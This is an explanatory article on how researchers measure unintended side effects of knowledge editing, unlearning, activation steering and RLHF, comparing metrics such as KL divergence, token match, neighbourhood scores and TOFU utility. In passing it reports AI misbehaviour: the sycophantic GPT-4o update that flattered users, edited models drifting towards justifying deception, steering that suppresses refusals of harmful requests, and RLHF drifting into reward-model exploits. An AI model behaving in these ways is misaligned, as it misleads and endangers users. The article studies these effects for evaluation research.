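# Measuring the side effects of targeted changes to language models: what next-token comparisons miss

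## What counts as a side effect, and what a next-token comparison reads

A large language model predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, using billions of numerical weights set during training. Developers often need to change a trained model, for example to correct an outdated fact or remove a copyrighted book. An edit is any deliberate change to a trained model for a stated purpose. A side effect is a change in behaviour that the people making the edit did not intend. Locality, or specificity, is the degree to which an edit leaves behaviour outside its purpose unchanged. Testers measure it by giving the unedited and edited models the same inputs and comparing their outputs. Often they compare only the models' predictions for the token right after the prompt, which takes little computation but misses many side effects.

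### Four kinds of edit

Knowledge editing changes a fact stored in a model. Researchers write the fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, and the edit replaces the object, so (Louvre, city, Paris) becomes (Louvre, city, London). A widely used method, ROME (rank-one model editing), changes the weights of a feed-forward layer in the middle of the network. It treats the layer as a lookup table in which the subject's internal representation is the key, and solves a least-squares problem to find the weight change that attaches a new value to that key. According to *Editing the Mind of Giants* (Hsueh, Huang and colleagues, 2024), an edited model should give the new answer to the edit prompt (reliability) and to related prompts such as rephrasings (generalization), and answer unrelated prompts as before (locality). In an example from *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Wang,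 Zhu and colleagues, 2023), an edit about the president of the USA should also change the answer about the country's head of government, but not the answer about the British prime minister.

Unlearning removes something a model has learned without replacing it. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) defines the goal as eliminating the influence of a forget set, the training examples to remove, while keeping the model useful for everything else. A retain set, which shares no examples with the forget set, stands in for "everything else". The targets range from novels to hazardous knowledge about biology, and one benchmark, TOFU, uses 200 fictitious authors so that researchers know exactly what the model learned. According to *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025), the edited model should approximate one trained on the retain set alone, which makes that model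 the right reference point. Usually nobody has trained it, so testers compare the edited model with the unedited one instead.

Activation steering changes a model's activations, the numbers computed inside the network as it runs, without changing its weights. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) ran a model on contrasting prompts such as "Love" and "Hate", recorded the activations at one layer, and took the difference. Adding this vector, scaled by a strength coefficient, to the activations for a new prompt pushes the output towards "Love". With a "weddings" vector added at the best layer, over 90% of completions contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2% without it. Steering is meant to change topic or sentiment without affecting fluency, relevance or general knowledge. But even in this early work, steering the model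 OPT cut a toxicity score from 0.134 to 0.112 while a disfluency score rose from 8.9 to 13.8.

Turner and colleagues added the vector at only some token positions. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, add it at every position of the prompt and response, so it acts each time the model generates a token. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) explains that a vector's effect on the output depends on the state it is added to, so the same vector can have different effects at different positions. A test at the first token therefore doesn't establish what the vector does at later ones.

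Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is by far the broadest of the four. For InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI hired 40 contractors to write example answers, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. The contractors then ranked alternative answers, and the researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a person would prefer. Finally, a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the language model to score well with the reward model. The aim was a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Apart from existing abilities, the researchers mostly did not state what the training should leave unchanged. Scores fell on tests of reading comprehension, commonsense completion and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues called this decline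 an "alignment tax" and greatly reduced it by mixing in ordinary pretraining updates.

After a fact edit, we can identify questions whose answers should not have changed. There are few such questions after RLHF, because it is meant to change the model's predictions on almost every prompt. A difference from the original model's predictions is therefore not a sign of damage.

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and fuel their anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the cause was probably a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes weakened the main signal that had held sycophancy in check. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that qualities such as being supportive "can have unintended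 side effects". But the reward was partly meant to make the model please users, so the harm was an excess of a quality OpenAI wanted, and a retain set of unrelated questions would be the wrong place to look for it. Calling it a side effect requires a written standard for the model's conduct, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, which discourages sycophancy.

### One prediction, two distributions

After any text, a language model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. These probabilities sum to one and are called the next-token distribution. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of four words and is edited so that its output places the Louvre in London. The test prompt is about a different building, "The Eiffel Tower is in".

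| Next word | Unedited model | Edited model |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| London | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Rome | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Oslo | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Both models put Paris first, so a check that compares only top answers scores this prompt as perfectly preserved, even though London has become seven times as likely. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence takes in the whole distribution. With $P$ for the unedited model and $Q$ for the edited one, it is

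$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{w}P(w)\,\ln\frac{P(w)}{Q(w)}$$

Rome and Oslo add nothing, since their ratio is 1 and the logarithm of 1 is zero. Paris adds 0.90 × ln(0.90/0.60) = 0.365. London adds 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.35) = −0.097. The total is 0.268 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The total is zero when the distributions are identical, and it has no upper limit.

With the edited model first, the same table gives 0.438 nats. The divergence weights each word by its probability under the model that comes first, and the order matters most for rare words. If an edit raises one word's probability from 0.0001 to 0.10 and shrinks all the others in proportion, the divergence is 0.105 nats with the unedited model first and 0.596 with the edited model first. For a word that falls from 0.10 to 0.0001, the two figures swap. Putting the unedited model first therefore makes the measure more sensitive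 to behaviour the model has lost, and putting the edited model first makes it more sensitive to behaviour the model has gained. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the divergence with the unedited model first, on random contexts. The other order, or both, would be better for someone worried that an edited model will start producing something new.

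A single-position divergence is a comparison like this at one place in the text, usually just after the prompt or, as in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026), at the position where the answer belongs. It doesn't measure differences in meaning. If two models give replies that mean the same thing, but one starts with "The" and the other with "It", the divergence can be large even though there is no harm.

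### Supplied text and the model's own text

To compare predictions beyond the first token, a tester has to decide what text the model is continuing. In teacher forcing, the tester supplies the whole text and records the model's prediction at each position. The supplied token is added to the context even if the model predicted a different one. In free generation, the model continues from the tokens it has already generated.

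Editing research has long used teacher forcing, in which the model predicts each token from the reference text before it rather than from its own output. In the protocol that *KLOD* (2026) follows, locality is the share of token positions in a reference continuation at which the edited and unedited models make the same prediction. Suppose the reference is "Paris, near the river", five tokens including the comma, and the edit changes the first prediction to "London". The test puts "Paris" back before the model predicts the next token, and the other four predictions stay the same, so the model scores 80%. When generating freely, the same model would write "London" and continue from there, quite possibly mentioning the Thames.

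There are good reasons to use teacher forcing all the same. Both models face identical contexts and no sampling is involved, so any difference comes from the edit. Free generation usually involves random sampling, and then somebody or something has to judge the text. (A sequence divergence, the KL divergence between the two models' distributions over whole responses, avoids the judge but not the sampling.)

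In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) made ten successive ROME edits to Llama 3 8B. They then ran a personality benchmark that uses only the next-token probabilities of "Yes" and "No", and found shifts near zero. Next, they reworded the prompts so that the original and edited models would write free answers, had a language model propose descriptions of how the answers differed, and tested each description on answers that model had not seen. On the personality prompts, an average of 41 out of 135 descriptions passed this test. Across three prompt collections, the edited model drifted towards Belarus, Albania and the USSR (one of the edits involved Tirana, the Albanian capital), and it more often endorsed dominance and justified harm or deception.

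The differences on the personality prompts were modest. The descriptions that held up had an average AUC of 0.63. AUC is the chance that the judge correctly orders a random pair of answers, one from each model, and guessing gives 0.5. Still, a tester would want to know about a modest drift towards justifying deception, and the one-token check showed almost no sign of it.

### Intended consequences and damage

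Neither a divergence nor a match rate can show whether a change was wanted. An edit that moves Lionel Messi to a new team may also have to change his league and country of residence. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) calls these ripple effects, and its benchmark, RippleEdits, tests them with six criteria. Suppose an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling. Four criteria require changes elsewhere. The new sibling must have Prince as a sibling, a question about the siblings of "Prince Roger Nelson" must get the same answer as one about Prince, and the answers to two kinds of chained question must change, such as the professions of Prince's siblings or the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records. The other two criteria require that Prince keep his existing siblings and that his mother stay the same.

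(The term needs care. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) uses "ripple effects" for *unintended* changes, so "fewer ripple effects" may be good news or bad depending on the paper.)

*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports changes that should follow from an edit separately from changes that should not. Across five editing methods on GPT-J, an average of 62.5% of the facts that should have changed with the edit did so, and 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same went from right to wrong. A count of changed answers would add these together, so an edit that correctly updated every related fact and broke nothing would look worse than one that changed only its target.

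*Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) counts a fact as deeply unlearned only if it can't be deduced from the facts that remain. A model that has forgotten who a child's father is may still be able to deduce the answer from the names of the child's mother and her husband. Deep unlearning therefore has to remove some of the supporting facts too, ideally as few as possible. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) contrasts this with editing, which follows a changed premise forward to its consequences, while deep unlearning works back from the target fact to the premises from which it could be deduced. If a retain set includes one of the premises that had to be removed, the evaluation will count its successful removal as damage.

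Sometimes nobody can say what should follow from a change to a model. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of telling a model that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots. They could both be American, both Canadian, or both something else, so there is no agreed probability for the model to put on "American" afterwards. If the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, many addresses are possible and none stands out. If the moon were made of cheese, we could hardly begin to list the consequences. Two rational agents can also draw different conclusions from the same information because their background beliefs differ. Hase and colleagues got exact reference answers by training language models from scratch on a semi-synthetic set of facts and fitting a Bayesian model to the same data. This approach doesn't help someone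 testing an existing commercial model.

Even a stock example of spillover is ambiguous. Suppose a model edited to place the Louvre in London becomes more likely to produce "Big Ben" when the Louvre comes up. Hsueh and colleagues count this as an unintended alteration, but some of the shift is arguably the edit working, since a Louvre in London would be near Big Ben.

A tester therefore has to sort the prompts, before running any of them, into those whose answers should change and those whose answers should not, and leave any undecidable ones out of the score. This sorting covers only the effects that someone anticipated. Cohen and colleagues write that it is unclear how to determine automatically which facts an edit should affect, and their benchmark does not explicitly check that editing the capital of France leaves the population of Poland unchanged. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors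 in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) raises the same objection to predefined sets of related facts in general.

### Four tests of a measure

A measure of side effects can miss real changes or show changes that aren't there. Four tests help to decide how far to trust it: whether it detects changes that someone planted on purpose, shows no change when nothing has changed, agrees with human judgement, and predicts failures in other uses. Passing one test validates the measure only in that respect.

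Pope and colleagues ran the planting test on their own method. They gave a Gemini model a hidden instruction to adopt one of 36 personas, four times each, and looked for the persona using prompts written for the other 35. In every run, at least one description matched the planted persona, and about 65% of the prompt groups produced a match. This is good evidence that the method can find large changes. But the personas were easy to detect, with an average AUC of 0.94, and the ROME edits produced nothing as easy to detect.

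Dorna and colleagues instead planted knowledge, training 30 models on the material to be forgotten and 30 without it. They then tested how well each of 12 unlearning measures distinguished the two groups. The best, Truth Ratio, had an AUC of 0.95, while ROUGE, which counts overlapping words, had 0.79. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) extended the comparison to 20 measures. These comparisons test whether a measure detects forgetting, but they do not validate the scores that are supposed to show that everything else survived.

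The natural control for the second test is to compare the unedited model with itself. Any difference found is the measure's noise floor. An exact KL divergence should be zero, while two sets of sampled answers from one model will always differ somewhat. Ong and colleagues used a harder control, steering with random directions that change the activations but don't represent any particular behaviour. Scores moved by about 0.007 on a four-point scale, compared with a median of 0.20 to 0.25 for the side effects they counted as real. Pope and colleagues report that, with personality prompts, none of 135 proposed differences held up for a model that had unlearned Harry Potter. This is reassuring but weaker evidence, because the model had changed. On another set of prompts, about 10 of 50 differences held up.

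There is less evidence on human judgement. Pope and colleagues used a language model to decide whether a description matched a planted persona, and found that its decisions agreed with people's about as well as people agreed with each other. A separate judge scored individual answers. Ong and colleagues checked their judge against a second language model and found a rank correlation of 0.93. This shows the two models were consistent, but they could share a bias.

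The last test matters most in practice, and measures that do well on the others can fail it. Some of the measures Dorna and colleagues examined use a model's loss on a text to infer whether the model was trained on it. One of these separated the two groups of models with an AUC of 0.93, but scored 0.48 out of 1 for stability after the researchers compressed unlearned models to 4-bit precision, a routine step before deployment. In steering, a common safety check measures how closely a new vector's direction matches that of the model's refusal vector. Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation between this similarity and the measured effect on refusal, so low similarity is not evidence that the vector is safe.

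OpenAI's sycophantic update failed in the same way on a much larger scale. The offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the positive results and released the update. It began rolling the update back three days later.

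## The locality measures used in editing, unlearning, steering and RLHF

Editing, unlearning, steering and RLHF each have their own ways of scoring locality. Some scores compare the edited model with the unedited one. Many others compare it with a dataset's answer key, so an unedited model can score poorly, and an edit can improve the score.

### Neighbourhood scores and token match

Researchers usually test fact edits on CounterFact or ZsRE. CounterFact contains 21,919 false statements to write into a model, each with neighbourhood prompts about other subjects that share the true answer. For an edit that moves the Louvre from Paris to London, a neighbourhood prompt could be "The Eiffel Tower is in". ZsRE contains questions with short answers, plus unrelated questions for testing locality.

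*Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues, 2023) defines the two standard CounterFact scores. Let $o^c$ be the correct answer, $o^*$ the answer the edit inserts, and $P^*$ the edited model's probabilities. The neighbourhood score is the share of neighbourhood prompts for which $P^*(o^c) > P^*(o^*)$. The neighbourhood magnitude is the difference $P^*(o^c) - P^*(o^*)$, averaged over those prompts.

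In the Eiffel Tower example above, the edited model gives Paris 0.60 and London 0.35, so the prompt passes with a magnitude of 0.25. The unedited model's magnitude was 0.85, but neither formula includes the unedited model, so a tester has to score it separately to find the drop. The formulas also leave out all words except the two answers being compared. If the edited model put 0.5 on Oslo, 0.3 on Paris and 0.2 on London, its top answer would be wrong, but the prompt would still pass. *HiEdit* (2026) still uses this two-answer comparison, under the name "specificity".

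For answers of several tokens, many papers instead report token match, the share of tokens for which the model's top prediction under teacher forcing is correct. The papers differ on which token counts as correct. One version uses the dataset's token. *KLOD* uses the unedited model's own top prediction, so the unedited model scores 100% by definition. *MetaKE* (2026) uses the same reference.

You can't infer a measure's formula from its name. *MuEdit* (2026) reports "locality" as top-1 accuracy on unrelated prompts and uses "specificity" for the success of the edit itself, which is nearly the opposite of that term's usual meaning.

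### CounterFact+ and the neighbourhood KL

Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues started from failures they had found by hand. They used ROME to place the Louvre in Rome in a small model, GPT-2 medium. After the edit, mentioning the Louvre made the model complete "Obama was born in" with "Rome" and raised the scores of related words such as "Vatican". CounterFact would miss the Obama error because its prompts don't mention the Louvre, and it would miss "Vatican" because it scores only two answers.

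They made one change for each problem. The neighbourhood KL is the KL divergence between the unedited and edited models' next-token distributions after a neighbourhood prompt, KL(unedited ‖ edited), averaged over the prompts. CounterFact+ puts the edited statement in front of each of CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts. For example, "The native language of Montesquieu is" becomes "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is", and the right continuation is still "French".

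They tested ROME, a successor called MEMIT that spreads the change over several layers, and a simple baseline that fine-tunes one layer within a limit on how far the weights can move. On GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, the neighbourhood scores were:

| Model | CounterFact | CounterFact+ |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Fine-tuned baseline | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| ROME | 0.79 | 0.33 |
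| MEMIT | 0.82 | 0.40 |

The unedited model also does worse on CounterFact+ than on CounterFact, perhaps because language models tend to repeat words they have just read. The gap between each edited model and the unedited one is therefore more informative than the raw score. From CounterFact to CounterFact+, this gap grows from 0.04 to 0.30 for ROME, from 0.01 to 0.23 for MEMIT, and from 0.04 to 0.09 for the fine-tuned baseline. The method that looks safest changes from MEMIT to the fine-tuned baseline.

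This showed up mainly because of the new prompts. On the original prompts, MEMIT also ranked as the safest of the three methods on GPT-J by neighbourhood KL. A more complete measure would have revealed little on prompts that did not trigger the problem. With the edited statement placed before the prompt, the divergence rose about fivefold for ROME and elevenfold for MEMIT, compared with 1.6-fold for the baseline.

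The KL values are oddly small, at most about 0.00002 on GPT-J, while later work on MEMIT reports tenths of a nat. One possible explanation is that the code averaged over the vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, whereas the published formula sums over it. If so, summing would give about 0.9 nats for ROME on CounterFact+. Either way, it isn't safe to apply a threshold from one of these papers to another.

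Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues tested one edit at a time, and they acknowledge that finding failures by manual inspection does not scale.

### How well the answer keys fit the model

In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined the locality scores themselves. They began with an unedited model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for which any sensible locality measure should report perfect preservation. The model answered 2,000 of ZsRE's locality questions, and a second language model judged whether each answer agreed with the dataset's.

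Only about 33% did. On the other 67%, the "knowledge" that an edit was supposed to preserve was never there.

They then applied two standard scores to each group. Strict accuracy requires the model to generate exactly the dataset's string. The model scored 0.5% on the questions it could answer. A chat model asked who played Desmond Doss's father in *Hacksaw Ridge* may well reply with a full sentence, which does not exactly match the string "Hugo Weaving". Teacher-forced token match gave 40.6% on the questions the model could answer and 37.6% on those it could not, a difference of three percentage points.

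Liu and colleagues attribute this to fluency. Once the tester has supplied "Massachusetts", the tokens of "Institute of Technology" are likely to follow whatever the question was. The same bias affects the comparison of old and new answers on CounterFact. The model's own answer matched the dataset's on 51% of the items. It ranked the dataset's answer above the new one on 97.6% of those items, and on 81.2% of the items it got wrong.

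Huang and colleagues partly address this by counting only the facts that the model gets right before the change and wrong after it. This removes false alarms about knowledge the model never had, but it still requires an answer key and doesn't measure changes in what the model says about anything the key doesn't cover.

Liu and colleagues drop the answer key altogether. Their baseline is the KL divergence at the last token of the question, which is where the model predicts the first token of its reply, with the unedited model first. They do not present this as new. Because a figure in nats is hard to interpret, they add a second measure, top-k overlap:

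$$\text{overlap}_k=\frac{|S_k\cap S_k^*|}{k}$$

$S_k$ is the set of the $k$ most likely next tokens in the unedited model, and $S_k^*$ is the corresponding set in the edited model. An overlap of 70% at $k=10$ means seven of the unedited model's ten most likely tokens are still in the edited model's top ten. The percentage is easy to read, but it ignores the probabilities. In the Eiffel Tower example, the overlap is 100% at both $k=1$ and $k=2$.

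### Validation against the regulariser

To show that their measures work, Liu and colleagues needed edits that were known to differ in how much they disturbed the model. They used a setting inside MEMIT, which chooses a weight change $\Delta$ by minimising

$$\sum_i\|(W+\Delta)k_i-m_i\|^2+\lambda\sum_j\|\Delta k_j\|^2$$

$W$ is the layer's existing weight matrix. The $k_i$ are the layer's inputs for the facts to edit, and the $m_i$ are the outputs that would produce the new answers. The $k_j$ are its inputs for background text, typically from Wikipedia. The second term, the regulariser, penalises any movement of the layer's output on that background text, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. The usual value is 15,000. Liu and colleagues made 2,000 edits at once with values up to a hundred times larger and smaller. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ZsRE, the results were:

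| Regulariser strength | Token match (%) | KL (nats) | Top-1 overlap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 38.5 | 0 | 100 |
| 1,500,000 | 39.4 | 0.046 | 82.6 |
| 150,000 | 42.2 | 0.448 | 56.0 |
| 15,000 (usual) | 43.4 | 0.659 | 43.6 |
| 1,500 | 43.1 | 0.761 | 38.4 |
| 150 | 42.9 | 1.032 | 29.4 |

As the regulariser weakens, KL rises and overlap falls at every step. Token match hardly changes, and every edited model scores better than the unedited one.

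Liu and colleagues summarise such patterns by computing Kendall's τ between each measure and the size of $\Delta k_j$. This rank correlation is 1 when two orderings agree completely and −1 when one reverses the other. For KL and top-k overlap, τ is 1.00 on both datasets. For strict accuracy, it is 0.20 on CounterFact and 0.73 on ZsRE. It is 0.87 for the two-answer comparison on CounterFact and 0.60 for token match on ZsRE.

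These figures make the old measures look better than they are, because Liu and colleagues report the correlation without its sign. On ZsRE, strict accuracy and token match mostly rise as the model moves further from its original state, so the correlations of 0.73 and 0.60 are in the wrong direction. The 0.20 correlation is also in the wrong direction. Only the two-answer comparison falls as it should, and on Llama it falls by less than three points over the whole range.

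The perfect correlations should also be discounted somewhat, because each rests on six points, and one of these is the unedited model, which has a KL of zero and an overlap of 100% by definition. The two-answer comparison also reaches 1.00 on CounterFact with another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On ZsRE, that model's KL drops from 5.02 to 4.76 at the weakest setting, although the average internal change keeps growing.

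Liu and colleagues also ranked ten editing methods on each dataset and checked whether the rankings agreed. The rankings by top-1 overlap agreed almost entirely (τ = 0.97), those by KL agreed fairly well (0.75), and those by strict accuracy agreed much less (0.28). They report −0.09 for the remaining old measure, but this compares a ranking by the two-answer comparison on CounterFact with a ranking by token match on ZsRE, so some disagreement was to be expected. The results for individual methods are more persuasive. On ZsRE, AdaEdit had the highest token match of the ten, 48.0%, but only 13.8% of the model's top predictions stayed the same after the edits.

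### Change and harm

Despite its perfect correlations, the validation does not show that the measure detects worse answers. The regulariser limits how far a few layers' outputs move on background text. Liu and colleagues showed that when those outputs move further, the next-token distribution usually does too. This justifies rejecting a measure that stays flat or moves in the opposite direction. But the test compares one kind of change with another, and nobody in the study judged whether the model's answers had got worse. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the regulariser's strength does not determine how specific an edit is, and that the last token of the question cannot represent a whole reply.

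The ZsRE edits teach the model to give short, bare answers. At the usual regulariser strength, strict accuracy on the locality questions rises from 0.2% to 5.2%, so the model has apparently begun to answer other questions in the same terse style. The new measures count a reply that now opens with "Hugo" instead of "The actor who played" as a large change, though it names the same man. Some of the damage they record on ZsRE may therefore be a change of format rather than a loss of knowledge. A developer might well object to the format change too.

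On the four tests described earlier, the KL and the overlap have passed a version of the planting test, and both have negligible noise. This study did not test whether they agree with human judgement or predict later failures.

### Target flips and other changes

A further analysis in *KLOD* shows what kind of change the old two-answer comparison misses. KLOD is an editing method that fine-tunes one layer while keeping the model's other predictions close to their original values. The analysis defines damage as 100 minus the locality score and divides it into target flips and other changes. A target flip is a position where the top prediction has switched to a token from the inserted answer. Every other switch counts as an "other change".

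These are the results after 3,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with and without the terms that preserve other predictions:

| Dataset and method | Damage | Target flips | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact, no preservation | 97.98 | 18.95 | 79.03 |
| CounterFact, full KLOD | 55.25 | 12.02 | 43.23 |
| ZsRE, no preservation | 49.07 | 0.09 | 48.97 |
| ZsRE, full KLOD | 13.53 | 0.05 | 13.48 |

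Without preservation, target flips account for about a fifth of the damage on CounterFact and 0.2% on ZsRE. This is probably because CounterFact's neighbour prompts call for the same type of answer as the edit, such as a city, so the inserted answer fits them. It rarely fits the unrelated questions in ZsRE.

Testing only whether London has become more likely than Paris therefore targets the rarer kind of damage. However, these models had received 3,000 edits, and the analysis checks each prompt only against the target of its own edit. If a question about the Eiffel Tower picked up an answer from an unrelated edit, that would count as an "other change", so inserted answers may spill over more often than the table indicates.

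*KLOD* also measures side effects at the edited fact itself, where an ordinary KL divergence is large because the edit worked. Its non-target KL removes the inserted token from both distributions, rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one, and compares the results. On CounterFact's edit prompts, the ordinary divergence for KLOD was 4.94 nats and the non-target divergence was 0.15, so nearly all of the change was intended. For LocFT-BF, an earlier fine-tuning method, the figures were 15.94 and 8.97, so the edit had also substantially changed the relative probabilities of the other tokens.

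### Retain-set scores in unlearning

Unlearning researchers test more of the model's answer than editing researchers do. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) established this approach. It computes three scores on each of three sets of questions, which are progressively further from the forgotten material: other fictitious authors (the retain set), real authors, and general facts about the world.

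The first measure is the probability of the correct answer. For the retain set, this is $P(a\mid q)^{1/|a|}$, where $q$ is the question, $a$ is the answer and $|a|$ is its length in tokens. The exponent keeps long answers from being penalized for their length. For questions about real authors and world facts, the score is the correct answer's share of the total probability given to a handful of options.

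ROUGE-L recall scores an answer that the model generates freely, choosing the most likely next token at each step. The score is the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the generated answer in the same order.

The truth ratio compares wrong answers with a right one. For "What genre of books does Carmen Montenegro predominantly write in?", the right answer is a paraphrase of the training text, ending in "Historical Fiction", and the wrong ones follow the same template but end in, say, "Romance". Maini and colleagues divide the average length-adjusted probability of the wrong answers by that of the paraphrase:

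$$R_{\text{truth}}=\frac{\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{\hat a\in A}P(\hat a\mid q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{P(\tilde a\mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

Here $A$ is the set of wrong answers and $\tilde a$ is the paraphrase. On data outside the forget set, *TOFU* reports $\max(0,\,1-R_{\text{truth}})$, so that higher is better. *TOFU* takes an arithmetic mean over the wrong answers, while *Replay What Matters* (2026) takes a geometric mean, so the two papers can report different truth ratios for the same model.

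The "model utility" is the harmonic mean of nine numbers, three scores on each of three sets of questions. Maini and colleagues chose this mean so that one very low score would pull the result down sharply even if the others were high. If eight scores are 0.9 and one is 0.1, the harmonic mean is 0.48, while the ordinary average is 0.81.

The combination is sensible because the scores miss different failures. Suppose unlearning pushes a model towards gibberish, and every candidate answer loses probability in the same proportion. The truth ratio and the multiple-choice share are both ratios, so neither changes, but ROUGE falls sharply. This case is realistic. Maini and colleagues saw models produce gibberish on all four sets of questions, including the forget set, after only two rounds of training, even with methods that trained on retain data. They also saw ROUGE fall while the probability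 of the right answer held steady.

Side effects were also smaller on data less closely related to what was unlearned. Unlearning 5% of the authors with a method called Gradient Difference lowered ROUGE sharply on the retain set, less on real authors, and hardly at all on world facts. A tester who used only general knowledge questions would have found almost no side effects.

All nine scores compare the edited model's outputs with reference answers, so identifying a loss requires running the same test on the unedited model. *SEPS* (2025) adds a direct comparison by measuring the cosine similarity in meaning between outputs from before and after unlearning.

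Benchmarks for hazardous knowledge rely more on multiple-choice accuracy. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, list it alongside ROUGE and probability as a general measure of both forgetting and utility. Accuracy records whether the correct option still ranks first, but not by how much.

Unlearning also uses KL divergence, mainly as a training objective. One of the methods in *TOFU* lowers the probability of the forget set while minimising

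$$\operatorname*{mean}_{s\in S_R}\;\operatorname*{mean}_{i\ge 2}\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\cdot\mid s_{<i})\,\|\,Q(\cdot\mid s_{<i})\big)$$

$P$ is the unedited model, $Q$ is the model in training, $S_R$ is the retain set, and $s_{<i}$ is the text of an example before its $i$-th token. The formula compares the two models at every token of a supplied text, but always under teacher forcing. After two rounds of training with this objective, a Llama-2-7B model answered a question about a forgotten author with a phrase that trailed off into "running running running". The objective did not cover that question or any text the model generated.

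Ren and colleagues reverse the retain-set KL, putting the edited model first, which makes it more sensitive to newly acquired behaviour. They also sum the KL over the tokens of each answer, whereas *TOFU* averages it. In either form, a low value on the training examples is weak evidence of locality, because training minimised that value directly.

The retain questions also share the weakness that CounterFact+ exposed in editing. Ren and colleagues describe an experiment in which an unlearned model failed to answer a retain question when researchers put a question about forgotten material before or after it. A benchmark that asks the two questions separately would have missed this failure. Later work suggests that forgotten material anywhere in the prompt acts as a signal for the model to behave as if it knew nothing.

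### Steering: divergence on harmless prompts and benchmark accuracy

Steering has no equivalent of CounterFact or TOFU. According to Ong and colleagues, researchers usually check for side effects after steering, using a few hand-picked measures. Two common choices are the KL divergence from the unsteered model's predictions on harmless prompts and accuracy on general benchmarks. Some researchers discard any candidate vector that pushes the divergence above a set limit.

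*Steering Externalities* (2026) measures the divergence at each token in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B-it, on harmful and harmless requests. It tests steering vectors that make the models more compliant or make them answer in JSON. The divergence was largest in the first few tokens of the response, then quickly levelled off. The early peak was especially high on harmful requests, where those tokens often determine whether the model refuses.

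For these vectors, it is appropriate to measure near the start of the response. The choice of prompts is the bigger problem, because limiting the shift on harmless prompts constrains it where it was smaller. A model steered towards JSON *should* open with a different token, but the same shift can also stop it from refusing a request.

Benchmark accuracy has the opposite weakness, because it can stay almost the same when a model changes a lot. The clearest figures come from editing, where *KLOD* reports average scores on five benchmarks covering mathematics, general knowledge, question answering, sentiment and translation. After 3,000 CounterFact edits with the UltraEdit method, Llama-3-8B-Instruct kept only 6.4% of its token predictions on the locality prompts, yet its benchmark average fell from 62.1 to 60.8. With LocFT-BF on ZsRE, locality was 51% and the benchmark average did not change.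 Benchmarks can show that a model still works in general, but they are no evidence that it still behaves as it did before the edits.

Ong and colleagues measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three models, rather than relying on a few chosen measures. The effects often differed by direction. Steering towards one behaviour could strengthen a second, while steering towards the second weakened the first, so a tester cannot infer the effect in one direction from the effect in the other.

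### The RLHF penalty

RLHF builds its comparison with an earlier model into the training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard objective:

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal D,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[r(x,y)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ a response, $\pi_\theta$ the model in training and $r$ the reward model's score. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is usually the model after training on human-written examples and before any reinforcement learning. The coefficient $\beta$ controls how strongly training penalizes moving away from it. Without this penalty, the model could drift into responses that exploit errors in the reward model.

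Nobody can add up the divergence over every possible response. As *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) explains, developers estimate it from the tokens of the responses that the model generates in training. If $c_t$ is the prompt plus the response so far, the penalty for the next token $y_t$ is

$$\beta\,\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid c_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid c_t)}$$

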